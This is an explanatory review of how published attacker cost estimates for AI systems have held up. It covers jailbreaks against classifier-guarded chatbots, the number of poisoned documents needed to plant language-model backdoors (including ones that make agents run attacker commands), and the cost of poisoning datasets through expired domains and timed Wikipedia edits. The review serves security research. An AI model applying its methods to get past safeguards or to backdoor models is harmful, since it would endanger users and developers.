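# How well published attacker cost estimates for AI systems have held up

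## What an attack cost estimate says and how to check one

An attack cost estimate is a published figure for how much someone would have to spend to make an AI system misbehave or to copy it. AI companies publish these figures as evidence that their protections work, and outside researchers publish them as warnings. Most concern large language models (the programs that generate text for chatbots and coding assistants) and their safeguards. Safeguards are measures against misuse, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, banning accounts, or using a separate model, called a classifier, to flag harmful inputs or outputs.

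Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a chatbot the AI company Anthropic had guarded with classifiers withstood more than 3,000 estimated hours of human attack. A year later, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), described an automated attack that got through a later version of the defence for about $330. These figures may not mean that the price of an attack fell sharply, because the 3,000 hours are people's time, while the $330 covers only the cost of running an attack that took months to develop.

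### The attacks and the units

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, defines the main attacks in terms similar to those below.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help with something its developer built it to refuse. For example, a user might reword a request about chemical weapons until the chatbot answers it. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, so an attacker who has one can reuse it.

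Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data to make the model misbehave. For example, someone might edit public web pages that a developer later collects, so that the finished model repeats a false claim about a product.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code unless the request contains a certain phrase, in which case it adds a security hole. An attacker can install a backdoor by poisoning the training data, or in other ways if they control the training process or the model itself.

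Model extraction means recovering a model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) or its training data by querying it. A customer might send a commercial model enough queries to work out the parameters of one layer, or get it to output a private email from its training text. Vassilev and colleagues list parameter theft and training data theft separately, but queries are the attacker's main expense in both.

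Anyone can download and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so users can also train its refusals away. That makes five common units of cost.

| Unit | Typical use | What one must know to interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | Jailbreaks, extraction | Which expenses the researchers counted |
| Expert hours | Human red teaming (authorised attempts to break a system in order to find its weaknesses) | The testers' skill, and how anyone measured the time |
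| Queries | Automated jailbreaks, extraction | The length and price of a query |
| Share or number of training documents | Poisoning, backdoors | The size of the whole training set |
| Fine-tuning steps (rounds of further training) | Removing refusals from open-weight models | The size of the model and of each batch of examples |

None of these measures converts into another at a fixed rate. UK AISI's attack used about 660,000 queries at a twentieth of a cent each, far less than a long conversation with a leading model would cost. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, object to query counts for this reason and count arithmetic operations instead. On one version of the open model Tulu 3, an attack that optimises its wording mathematically needed about 521 trillion operations per request to succeed on half of the requests. A simple attack with ready-made templates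 needed about 41 trillion. Both reached that success rate within a limit of ten queries. But counting operations leaves out human labour and requires the target's parameter count, which companies seldom publish for closed models.

Estimates in hours are less precise than they look. Sharma and colleagues inferred theirs from usage logs, calibrated with participants' own reports, and got a mean of 4,720 hours with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The often-quoted "3,000 hours" is the cautious, low end of that range. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on UK AISI's testing, reports that the time to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, but those times are for specialists who do this professionally.

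The conclusion drawn from a poisoning estimate can depend on whether it gives the poisoned documents as a share of the training set or as a number. One document in a thousand means 1,000 documents in a training set of a million, and a million documents in a set of a billion. Bigger training sets therefore offer protection if an attack needs a fixed share of the documents, but little if it needs a fixed number.

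### Upper and lower bounds

A successful attack proves an upper bound, which is that under the conditions of the test, the attack costs at most what the attackers paid. A lower bound is the claim that an attack costs at least some amount. It usually rests on failed attempts, which are evidence only about the attackers and methods involved. Herley (2016) writes in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that "things can be declared insecure by observation, but not the reverse". *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that security claims have to improve the way theories do in Karl Popper's philosophy of science, as people find counterexamples to them.

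Failed attacks can be used to estimate the minimum number of tries an attacker would need. Suppose a tester draws *n* candidate jailbreaks at random from a pool and none of them works. If a share *p* of the pool did work, the chance of *n* straight failures would be (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the working share is below roughly 3/*n*, and that an attacker drawing from the same pool would need at least about *n*/3 tries on average. After 1,000 failures, that means at least about 330 tries.

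Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study by the research organisation FAR.AI, use this rule to put the price of a universal jailbreak above $14,200 for models that resisted every jailbreak they tried. The calculation is careful, but twice as many failed tries at the same price each would roughly double the bound without any change in the model. The bound also covers only attacks fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to the target's responses, and they name Boundary Point Jailbreaking as one.

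Infinite prices need even more careful reading. Ehghaghi and colleagues set the cost to infinity when an attack never reaches a 50% success rate within its budget. The mathematical attack mentioned above gets an infinite price on the open model Qwen3-4B, although it succeeded on 36% of requests. That rate could be enough for an attacker who needs only one answer.

Upper bounds also depend on conditions. UK AISI's $330 figure is proven only for an attacker whose accounts are never banned, because the accounts it used were exempt from bans. It expects that ordinary accounts would probably have lost access after repeated flags.

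### The parts of the cost

The full cost of an attack has five parts. Development is inventing the method and building the tools. Search is finding a version that works on a particular target, and verification is making sure that it works reliably. Access covers accounts, replacements for banned ones and, for poisoning, getting documents into somebody's training data. Last comes the work of using the result, because a model's answer is rarely the thing the attacker ultimately wants. An attacker pays for development once and can spread it over every later use:

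> cost per use = (development ÷ number of uses) + search + verification + access + use of the result

Everything after the first term is the running cost, which is the cost of using an already developed attack once more. One use means one campaign against one target. Someone with a universal jailbreak can spread the cost of search and verification over many requests.

Suppose, for illustration, that months of research on an attack cost $100,000 in salaries and each use costs $330 to run. The first use costs $100,330, but the average cost per use falls to $1,330 over a hundred uses and $430 over a thousand. Whether the attack is cheap depends mostly on how many people can share it and how long it keeps working.

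*AutoRISE* (2026), which describes an automated system for discovering jailbreaks, gives a real example of this arithmetic. Discovery cost about $116, and testing each further model cost $1 to $3. Spread across a hundred models, discovery adds about $1.16 to the cost of each. But the $116 covers only the charges for calling models over two runs, not the time of the people who designed the system.

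Verification accounts for a large part of many evaluation costs. In *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025), roughly $400 of a $600 evaluation went on a second model that judged whether each response counted as a success, and initial development cost about $150 more. Judging took 54–72% of the spending in *AutoRISE*. An attacker's costs could be higher or lower than these researchers' costs. The $400 covered more than 72,000 judgements across 12 models, while a chemist who wants one answer can read it and see whether it makes sense. A novice may be unable to do this, and Sharma and colleagues point out that non-experts typically cannot check scientific claims themselves.

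The cost also depends on how the attacker organises the checking. Timm and colleagues price two strategies for attacking Grok 4.5 in chemistry, with the model's defences identical in both cases. An attacker who tries each candidate on 8 requests, and runs the full test of about a hundred only on the promising ones, pays an expected $102. An attacker who runs the full test on every candidate pays $719.

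Published totals can also include expenses that no attacker would have, or omit ones that every attacker would. *MetaPI* (2026) reports about $152 for work on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. Of that, $87 went on testing defences, which only a defender would need to do. The total also excludes every call to a model running on the researchers' own hardware, because no one billed them for those calls.

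The cost of using the result is the hardest to see, since most studies stop once the model complies. A jailbreak can make the model's answers worse, which means more failed experiments or further questions for the attacker. Zhu, Wang and colleagues measured this loss of capability in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). Boundary Point Jailbreaking reduced capability by less than 5% on the three models tested, while the attack that came closest to it at evading the classifiers reduced it by 10–14%. On that evidence, the loss adds little to the attacker's cost for the best attacks, though it could add more for cruder ones.

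### What makes a comparison fair

Comparing an estimate with a later result makes sense only if both use the same goal, access and success criterion, and include the same parts of the cost.

The attacker's goal can differ even between studies that appear to test the same thing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published set of supposedly forbidden requests. Of the ten about political activities, they judged that answering only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly fine. A cheap jailbreak on such requests is poor evidence of what it would cost to get help with a weapon.

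Access means which parts of the system the attacker can use or control. The categories Vassilev and colleagues distinguish include attackers who can only send queries, those who control some training data, and those who control the model's parameters. A cost estimate that assumes control of the parameters does not apply to a paying customer of a closed service. Access also includes any exemption from bans.

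Papers that use the same terms can define success differently. Timm and colleagues required a universal jailbreak to work on at least 75% of 72 requests in a domain. Sharma and colleagues required answers to all ten of their questions, with at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give, so a jailbreak could easily pass one test and fail the other.

The number of tries matters just as much. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported an attack success rate (the share of attempts or requests on which an attack works) of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study's own method could use 392 responses to each request, while the rival got a single response after it had finished optimising. If attempts are independent, a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The expected cost of one success is then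 the cost per attempt divided by the success rate, so a 1% success rate means paying for a hundred attempts on average. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026), which presents a defence against jailbreaks spread over several messages, reports attacker effort per success alongside the success rate. The defence cut the average success rate from 74.9% to 14.5%, which would multiply the expected effort about fivefold if each attempt took the same work as before.

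Automated judges add their own errors. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured failure rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system.

### Three verdicts

When the conditions match, a later test can support one of three verdicts. An estimate *held* if later attackers spent about the same, or if serious attempts with new methods failed to get below a claimed lower bound. It was *too high* if someone reached the same goal for clearly less, which means defenders had been overconfident. It was *too low* if attackers had to spend clearly more than estimated.

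Showing that an estimate is too high is easier than showing it is too low, because one cheaper attack is enough. The old price is still a valid upper bound, but security planners can no longer rely on it to predict what an attacker will pay. Showing that an estimate is too low takes more evidence, because a second team that fails to match the price may just be less skilled. Sufficient evidence would be an item missing from the original bill, such as the cost of replacing banned accounts, or several competent teams following the same method and all paying more.

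Timm and colleagues priced two testing strategies, and the costs differed by a factor of roughly five to eleven across the targets they broke. A gap of less than about tenfold between two cost figures is therefore weak evidence of an error unless both use the same accounting method.

It is often impossible to tell whether an estimate has held up. Nobody may have repeated the test, or the company may have replaced the model. The original study may also not define a successful attack clearly enough for others to apply the same standard. Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of attack success rates are frequently ambiguous and that published code often omits the calculation. The 3,000 hours and the $330 are not enough by themselves to judge an estimate either, because they concern different versions of the defence and count different parts of the cost.

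## Training experiments on how much poisoned data a backdoor needs

Estimates for data poisoning are easier to check than the 3,000 hours and the $330, because researchers have measured nearly the same backdoor twice and counted the poisoned data in the same way. Until 2025, they usually stated the amount an attacker needs as a share of the training data. In larger experiments from October 2025, a roughly constant number of poisoned documents was enough to create one simple backdoor, regardless of the size of the training set. The earlier measurements have held up, but the way people extrapolated from them to larger models has not.

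Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant using smaller, more carefully checked datasets. Post-training usually starts with fine-tuning on example answers, followed by preference training, in which the model learns which of two answers people prefer. An attacker can poison either stage, but outsiders can reach web text much more easily than post-training data.

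### Why researchers counted in shares

Many early experiments used a training set of fixed size, so the share and the number of poisoned examples rose together. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023), for example, replaced between 1% and 10% of 5,200 examples, or 52 to 520. A share also describes some attackers' access well, because somebody who can edit part of Wikipedia controls a certain share of any dataset that includes it.

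If an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, the amount of poisoned text needed grows with the model, because developers train larger models on more text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, poisoning 0.1% of the data takes 12 million tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 260 million for one with 13 billion.

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, put the number of poisoned examples needed at about 100. They poisoned the fine-tuning data so that a model would judge any text containing a chosen phrase, such as "James Bond", to be positive. With 100 falsely labelled examples, the model misjudged 92.8% of negative test passages that contained the phrase. With 100 correctly labelled examples, which a human checker would let through, it misjudged 55.6%, and with 400 it misjudged 77.6%.

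But the 100 examples made up roughly 2% of a training set of only about 5,000, and the model went through the whole set ten times. When Wan and colleagues stopped after two passes, the falsely labelled examples worked on only 21.4% of passages, though stopping early also lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.5%. Larger models were easier to poison for this goal. For a second goal, ruining the answer to any task that mentioned the phrase, the smallest model (770 million parameters) lost more than the largest (11 billion), with average drops of 36.9 and 25.0 points.

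Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) moved the attack to pretraining in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch with 0.1% of the text poisoned, then put them through ordinary post-training to see which effects remained. Three of the four attacks they tried still had a measurable effect. Some poisoned models produced gibberish or repeated their private instructions after a trigger, and others made biased comparisons between products or facts without one. The fourth attack, a backdoor meant to switch off refusals, did not survive post-training.

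The team had chosen the 0.1% budget, and the experiment did not establish it as a minimum. To look for a minimum, Zhang and colleagues took their strongest attack, the gibberish backdoor, and cut the share of poisoned data tenfold at a time. The attack still clearly worked at 0.001%, but not at 0.0001%. Models of every size trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% always meant about a million tokens. These runs therefore could not show whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data (one token in every 100,000) or a fixed amount (about a million tokens).

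### Fixed poison in a growing training set

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) separated the two readings by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the training set grew. The team, mainly from UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, to vary the quantity of clean text without changing the model size. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each of the eight combinations of model and training set size, the team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They trained three models at each poison level, for a total of 72.

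The backdoor again made models produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is low for text that a language model predicts well and high for random text. They compared the models' output on 300 test passages with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 already indicated visibly broken text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size at the end of training. With 100 documents, no model reliably learned the backdoor.

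The larger models were no harder to poison. In the graphs in Anthropic's announcement, the smallest model finished with a rise of about 240 after 250 documents, while the two largest finished with rises of 400 to 500. With 500 documents, all four sizes finished between about 355 and 460.

Because the experiments tested only three quantities of poisoned documents, the true threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 250, and it could differ between models. The results still rule out by a wide margin that a backdoor needs a constant share of the training data. A hundred documents failed in the training set of 6 billion tokens. At a constant share, the set of 260 billion tokens, 43 times as large, would have needed more than 4,300 documents, but 250 were enough.

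Some of that gap may come from the models rather than the data, since larger models learn from fewer examples. In the test that held the model fixed, at 600 million parameters, the clean text varied only fourfold, from 6 billion to 24 billion tokens. If the attack needed a constant share of the training data, the largest of those sets would have required more than 400 poisoned documents, but 250 still worked. So there is good evidence that scaling up a model and its data together does not protect it, but weaker evidence that the amount of clean text alone makes no difference.

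### How large the error was

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. The table converts the shares that Zhang and colleagues tested into numbers of documents of that length.

| Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents at 0.1% | Documents at 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 0.007% | 3,600 | 36 |
| 40 billion | 0.001% | 23,800 | 240 |
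| 100 billion | 0.0004% | 59,500 | 600 |
| 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 | 1,550 |

For the largest model, the old estimate was about 620 times too high starting from 0.1%, and about six times too high starting from 0.001%. The lower figure is the fairer comparison because it concerns the same goal and came from a search for the minimum. The 0.1% budget also covered harder goals that Souly and colleagues did not test in these runs. A sixfold gap is small enough that differences in method could explain much of it.

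The direction of the error also depends on the size of the training set. At 6 billion tokens, the 0.001% rule predicts that 36 documents would be enough, but 100 failed. The rule matches the 250-document figure at about 42 billion tokens. It underestimates the number of documents needed for smaller training sets and overestimates it for larger ones, by a margin that grows with the training set.

The two studies agree when the poisoned data is counted in tokens. In Zhang and colleagues' 2024 experiments, the gibberish backdoor clearly worked at a million tokens but not at 100,000. In Souly and colleagues' 2025 experiments, it worked at 420,000 but not at 168,000, both within the earlier range. The agreement is imperfect evidence, because the 2024 team tested its models after post-training and the 2025 team tested theirs before. But by the standards set out earlier, the 2024 measurement held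 up, and the constant-share rule overestimated the poisoned data needed for large models.

It is uncertain how far beyond 13 billion parameters the newer result holds, and the leading commercial models are much larger. The data do allow a rough bound if the number of documents needed grows as a power *b* of the number of training tokens, with models growing alongside. More than 100 documents were necessary at 6 billion tokens and at most 250 at 260 billion, so *b* must be below about 0.24. A training set a hundred times larger, at 26 trillion tokens, would then require at most about 770 documents, compared with 25,000 if the required share of the training data stayed constant. This extrapolates from one easy backdoor, and it fails if the trend changes at larger scales. Even so, a planner who wants a cautious figure for that backdoor should use hundreds of documents.

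### Other backdoors and the fine-tuning stage

Souly and colleagues also tested whether the pattern held for backdoors that do something other than produce gibberish. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen.

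In one version of the experiment, the backdoor needed thousands of poisoned examples rather than hundreds. The team used batches made up entirely of poisoned examples (a batch is the group of examples that a model processes before each update of its parameters). The backdoor took hold after four of these batches, or about 4,100 examples at 1,024 per batch, whether the model had already seen 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches of clean text. Poisoned examples seem to be less effective when they are concentrated like this, and the team suspects that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. Real attackers would be unlikely to have this problem, because their documents would end up scattered through the training set.

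Fine-tuning gave similar results with a more dangerous goal. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. They fitted a formula to the results, in which *n* is the size of the training set and *m* is the number of poisoned examples:

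> success rate = 0.86 × *n*<sup>−*k*</sup>, where *k* = 0.86<sup>*m*</sup>

Each additional poisoned example reduces *k* by 14%, and the smaller *k* is, the less the size of the training set matters. By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 (3%) and about 34 in a set of 100,000 (0.034%). Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so the exact form means little.

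They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's paid service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples made the model switch languages more than 80% of the time, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a study of fine-tuning backdoors, also describes tens of poisoned examples as typical of successful attacks.

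The learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the model, affected the number of poisoned examples required far more than the clean data did. Lowering it sixteenfold raised the number required to backdoor GPT-3.5 Turbo from 20 to 90. The developer chooses the learning rate, so an attacker cannot know in advance how many examples will be enough.

The Llama experiment shows only that unrelated data does not dilute this backdoor. The clean examples that Souly and colleagues added were harmless instructions, and the number of refusals of harmful requests always matched the number of poisoned examples. A developer who added thousands of extra refusals might get a different result. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), which measured how often fine-tuned models mentioned a chosen entity, found that mixing in clean data could weaken that attack.

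### When the share still matters

A plausible reason clean data does so little against a backdoor is that it almost never contains the trigger. A model can train on another hundred billion tokens of ordinary text without seeing an example where the trigger is followed by anything other than gibberish.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives a mathematical account of part of this. It analyses a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes, to find how strong (roughly, how conspicuous) a trigger must be when a share π of one class is poisoned. If the neuron can only weigh features fixed in advance, the required strength grows as π<sup>−1/2</sup>, so an attacker who poisons a hundredth as much data needs a trigger ten times as strong. If it can learn a new feature, as modern networks do, it develops a detector for the trigger. The required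 strength then grows only as π<sup>−1/4</sup>, so the same reduction in poisoned data needs a trigger about 3.2 times as strong.

In experiments on small image datasets, Seddik and Seddik also found that networks which learn features need weaker triggers. Their result explains why estimates based on simpler models would exaggerate the attacker's burden, but the figure of 250 documents remains an experimental finding because their formula does not imply a constant number. The share of poisoned data still matters in the formula, though less, and the number of examples does not appear because the formula assumes unlimited data.

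For an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general, the right measure of poison is its share of the training data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on partly corrupted text and measured their perplexity on clean text. The damage grew approximately as a power of the corrupted share, with an exponent that depended on model size and training length. Clean documents reduce the damage because they teach the skill that the poison degrades.

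Planting false beliefs probably falls between these cases. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues added false medical articles to a popular training dataset. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes their central result that replacing a million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. The 2,000 articles cost $5 to generate. According to NYU Langone, the researchers' medical centre, the usual benchmarks for medical models did not detect the poisoning.

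According to TechSpot, Alber and colleagues projected that a similar attack on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. That training set is 20 times the size of the smaller one, and the number of articles and the cost rise by the same factor, so the projection assumes that the attacker must poison a constant share of the data. If a constant number of articles were enough, the attack would still take 2,000 articles and cost $5, and the projection would be 20 times too high.

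The gibberish experiments can't show which is right, because vaccine misinformation has no trigger and competes with accurate articles, which become more numerous as the training set grows. The closest comparison is the biased beliefs that Zhang and colleagues planted, but they tested those only at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, so the $100 projection has not been confirmed or refuted.

Whether a backdoor needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents makes little difference to the cost of writing the poisoned text. Alber and colleagues paid $5 per million tokens. At that price, even 0.1% of 260 billion tokens, the volume that was supposed to protect large models, would cost about $1,300. None of these figures include the expensive part, which is getting the documents into somebody's training set. Anthropic says of its own result that attackers are limited mainly by access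 to training data, and that one who could guarantee the inclusion of a single web page could just make the page longer.

### Harder goals and later training

Making a model produce gibberish is an easy, low-stakes goal. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code or bypassing safeguards, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant.

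Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more damaging backdoor, meant to make an agent run a program of the attacker's choosing on the user's machine. They trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch and made them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. Only the pretraining data was poisoned, so the backdoor had to survive three rounds of clean post-training.

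The largest model, trained with 0.1% of the text poisoned, issued the attacker's command on 92.7% of test requests when the trigger was an ordinary kind of file path that a user might well mention. It did so on 10.5% of requests when the trigger was a rare string hidden in material that the agent reads. Both figures count a request as a success if any of 32 attempts worked, so an attacker with a single attempt would do worse.

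The effect of smaller doses can be judged only from the rare string. In a single training run at each dose, the success rate after post-training was 20.0% with 0.1% of the text poisoned, 0.8% with 0.01%, and 1.4% with 0.0005%. Hu and colleagues attribute the slight rise at the smallest dose to chance. That dose consisted of 2,500 short documents, or about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 tokens that reliably produced gibberish in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The success rate was only 1.4%, even with 32 attempts at each request, but the goal was harder and success was measured after post-training.

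An estimate of 250 documents for hijacking a computer-operating agent would therefore be too low for the attack Hu and colleagues carried out. Their experiments leave open whether this attack needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents, because all their models trained on 100 billion tokens. Better technique could also reduce the amount of poison needed. With the same amount of poison and the file-path trigger, the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time when the documents stated the hidden rule in ordinary prose, but 3.2% of the time when they acted it out in sample conversations. Larger models were more vulnerable here too, with success rates of 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% from the smallest to the largest.

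The evidence on whether such backdoors survive later training is mixed. Hu and colleagues cite the 2025 experiments as showing that they do, but Souly and colleagues write that they did not assess survival under realistic conditions. They did test a stand-in for safety training, in which they fine-tuned models that had the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. About a hundred such examples cut the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training on Pythia brought it close to zero.

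*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar reversal. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples in fine-tuning produced a backdoor that worked on more than 90% of triggered prompts, but later preference training on clean data deactivated it.

One possible explanation for these results is that post-training mainly removes the behaviour it directly addresses. Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, so it directly counters a backdoor that switches refusals off, and that backdoor disappeared in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues as well. Ordinary post-training would not be expected to cover random text after a strange string, or one particular command after a certain file path, and both of those backdoors survived it. If so, the easiest backdoors for an attacker to preserve are those whose behaviour the developer did not think to train against.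 However, these studies were not designed to test this explanation, and their models, amounts of poisoned data and training methods all differ.

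## Measurements of what it costs to place poisoned data in public datasets

In all the training experiments, the researchers put the poison in the dataset themselves. Until 2023, hardly anyone had checked whether an outsider could do the same. In the 2023 talk *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, Carlini counted about 6,000 papers on attacking machine learning and almost no "real" attacks. Carlini attributed this to researchers often studying how much damage an attack could do rather than whether anyone could carry it out.

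Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, by checking the live internet, that for $60 a year an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two public datasets for training image models. The figure was sound as a price for controlling images, but it did not measure the price of damaging a model. Dataset maintainers have since partly blocked this way of gaining control.

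### Why 0.01% seemed to be enough

The 0.01% target goes back to *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), in which Carlini and Terzis attacked CLIP-style models. These models learn from captioned images to match pictures with text, and can then sort new pictures into categories described in words. Older attacks required poisoning rates that would have meant altering a million images in the original CLIP dataset, which Carlini and Terzis called unrealistic.

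Their own attacks needed far fewer poisoned images. They used 300 out of 3 million (0.01%) to plant a backdoor that made the model misclassify pictures with a small patch on them, with a 50% success rate. Getting one particular picture misclassified was easier, and three poisoned images were enough to do it 40% of the time.

At the same share of LAION-400M, those 300 images would become about 41,000. The 2021 experiments do not show whether a backdoor would need that many or whether 300 would still be enough. Attacks on single pictures seemed harder in a larger dataset. In a second, larger dataset, 15 poisoned images out of 15 million worked only 20% of the time, although this was the same share as in the first dataset and five times as many images. So the near-constant number of poisoned examples that later experiments found for a language model backdoor may not carry over to image models.

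### What $60 bought

A dataset of billions of images is too large to share easily, and distributing copies raises privacy and copyright problems. Maintainers usually publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each image, and users download the images themselves. A user who downloads an image in 2023 gets whatever the website sends then, even if the maintainer saw a harmless photograph there in 2021. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this difference split-view poisoning, and they estimated the cost of carrying it out through expired domains. When the owner of a website stops paying for its domain name, anyone can register the name and decide what appears at the old addresses.

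The team looked up the domains in ten datasets in May and August 2022. They counted a domain as buyable only if every lookup failed and a registrar (a company that sells domain names) was offering it directly, which excluded names held by speculators. They then ranked the domains by images per dollar, using July 2023 prices. The table shows their results for a budget of $1,000.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
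|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |

The paper's text gives a range of 0.02% to 0.79% across all ten datasets, slightly higher than the range in its table. Older datasets generally had more expired domains, but even on the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of it, because collecting the images had taken nearly a year and some domains had expired in that time.

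Small purchases cost the least per image because an attacker buys the cheapest images first. In LAION-400M, $60 buys about 41,000 images, at an average of 0.15 cents each. A budget of $1,000 buys at least 204,000 images, at an average of up to half a cent each.

The attack reaches only people who download the dataset after the attacker buys the domains. To count downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. LAION-400M had at least ten full downloads a month, and the ten datasets together had more than 800 in six months. At ten downloads a month, an attacker who paid $60 to control the domains for a year would reach about 120 downloads of LAION-400M, at 50 cents each. These include downloads by people who never trained a model that anyone else would use.

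### From controlling images to damaging a model

Carlini and colleagues' server returned a "not found" error for every image request, so they never served a poisoned image. To look for signs that someone else had already used the attack, they searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In CC-3M, they found one such domain by comparing how similar the images looked. It belonged to a speculator whose site returned an advertisement for every request. They found nothing malicious in a sample of a few thousand domains from LAION-400M.

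To measure the effect on a model, the team poisoned a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP-type model on it. They chose 20 target pictures and used 1,000 poisoned images for each, or 0.00025% of the dataset. They tried to make the model mistake ten of the targets for some other object and succeeded with six. They also tried to make a safety filter flag the other ten, which were harmless, as unsuitable, and succeeded with nine.

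For this test, Carlini and colleagues raised the budget from $60 to as much as $1,000 in domains for each group of ten targets. The attacker controls the images but not the captions, which the maintainer has already fixed, so they must buy domains where the captions suit the target. To make the model classify an unrelated picture as an apple, for example, the attacker needs addresses whose captions mention apples, and the cheapest 0.01% of the dataset may not include enough of them.

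The experiment therefore showed that about $1,000 in domain fees is enough to cause several narrow errors in an open model, provided the developer downloads the dataset after the domains are bought and does not check it. This figure leaves out the researchers' time. The experiment did not damage a commercial model, and a company's own data filtering or later training might have weakened the effect.

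### Getting text into a language model's training data

Anthropic defended publishing the 250-document result partly by arguing that the attacker's main obstacle is access to the training data. It also argued that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must choose the poisoned text before the defender inspects the dataset and the trained model.

In 2023, placing poisoned data in image datasets was cheap, so the argument that attackers lack access would have been weak. Text is different because most developers do not download it from a fixed list of web addresses that an attacker can read in advance. Researchers have estimated the odds of inserting poisoned text by two other routes, but not the cost in dollars.

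Developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia rather than the live site. Editors undo most vandalism quickly, but a bad edit stays in a snapshot permanently if it is copied before they undo it. In 2022, the snapshots followed a published schedule and a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues combined this with 18 months of records on how fast editors reverse changes. Without making any edits themselves, they estimated that a well-timed edit to the English Wikipedia had at least a 6.5% chance of getting into a snapshot. For the other languages they studied, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They expected bans and limits on editing to stop anyone from poisoning 6.5% of the encyclopedia, which is how people sometimes interpret the number.

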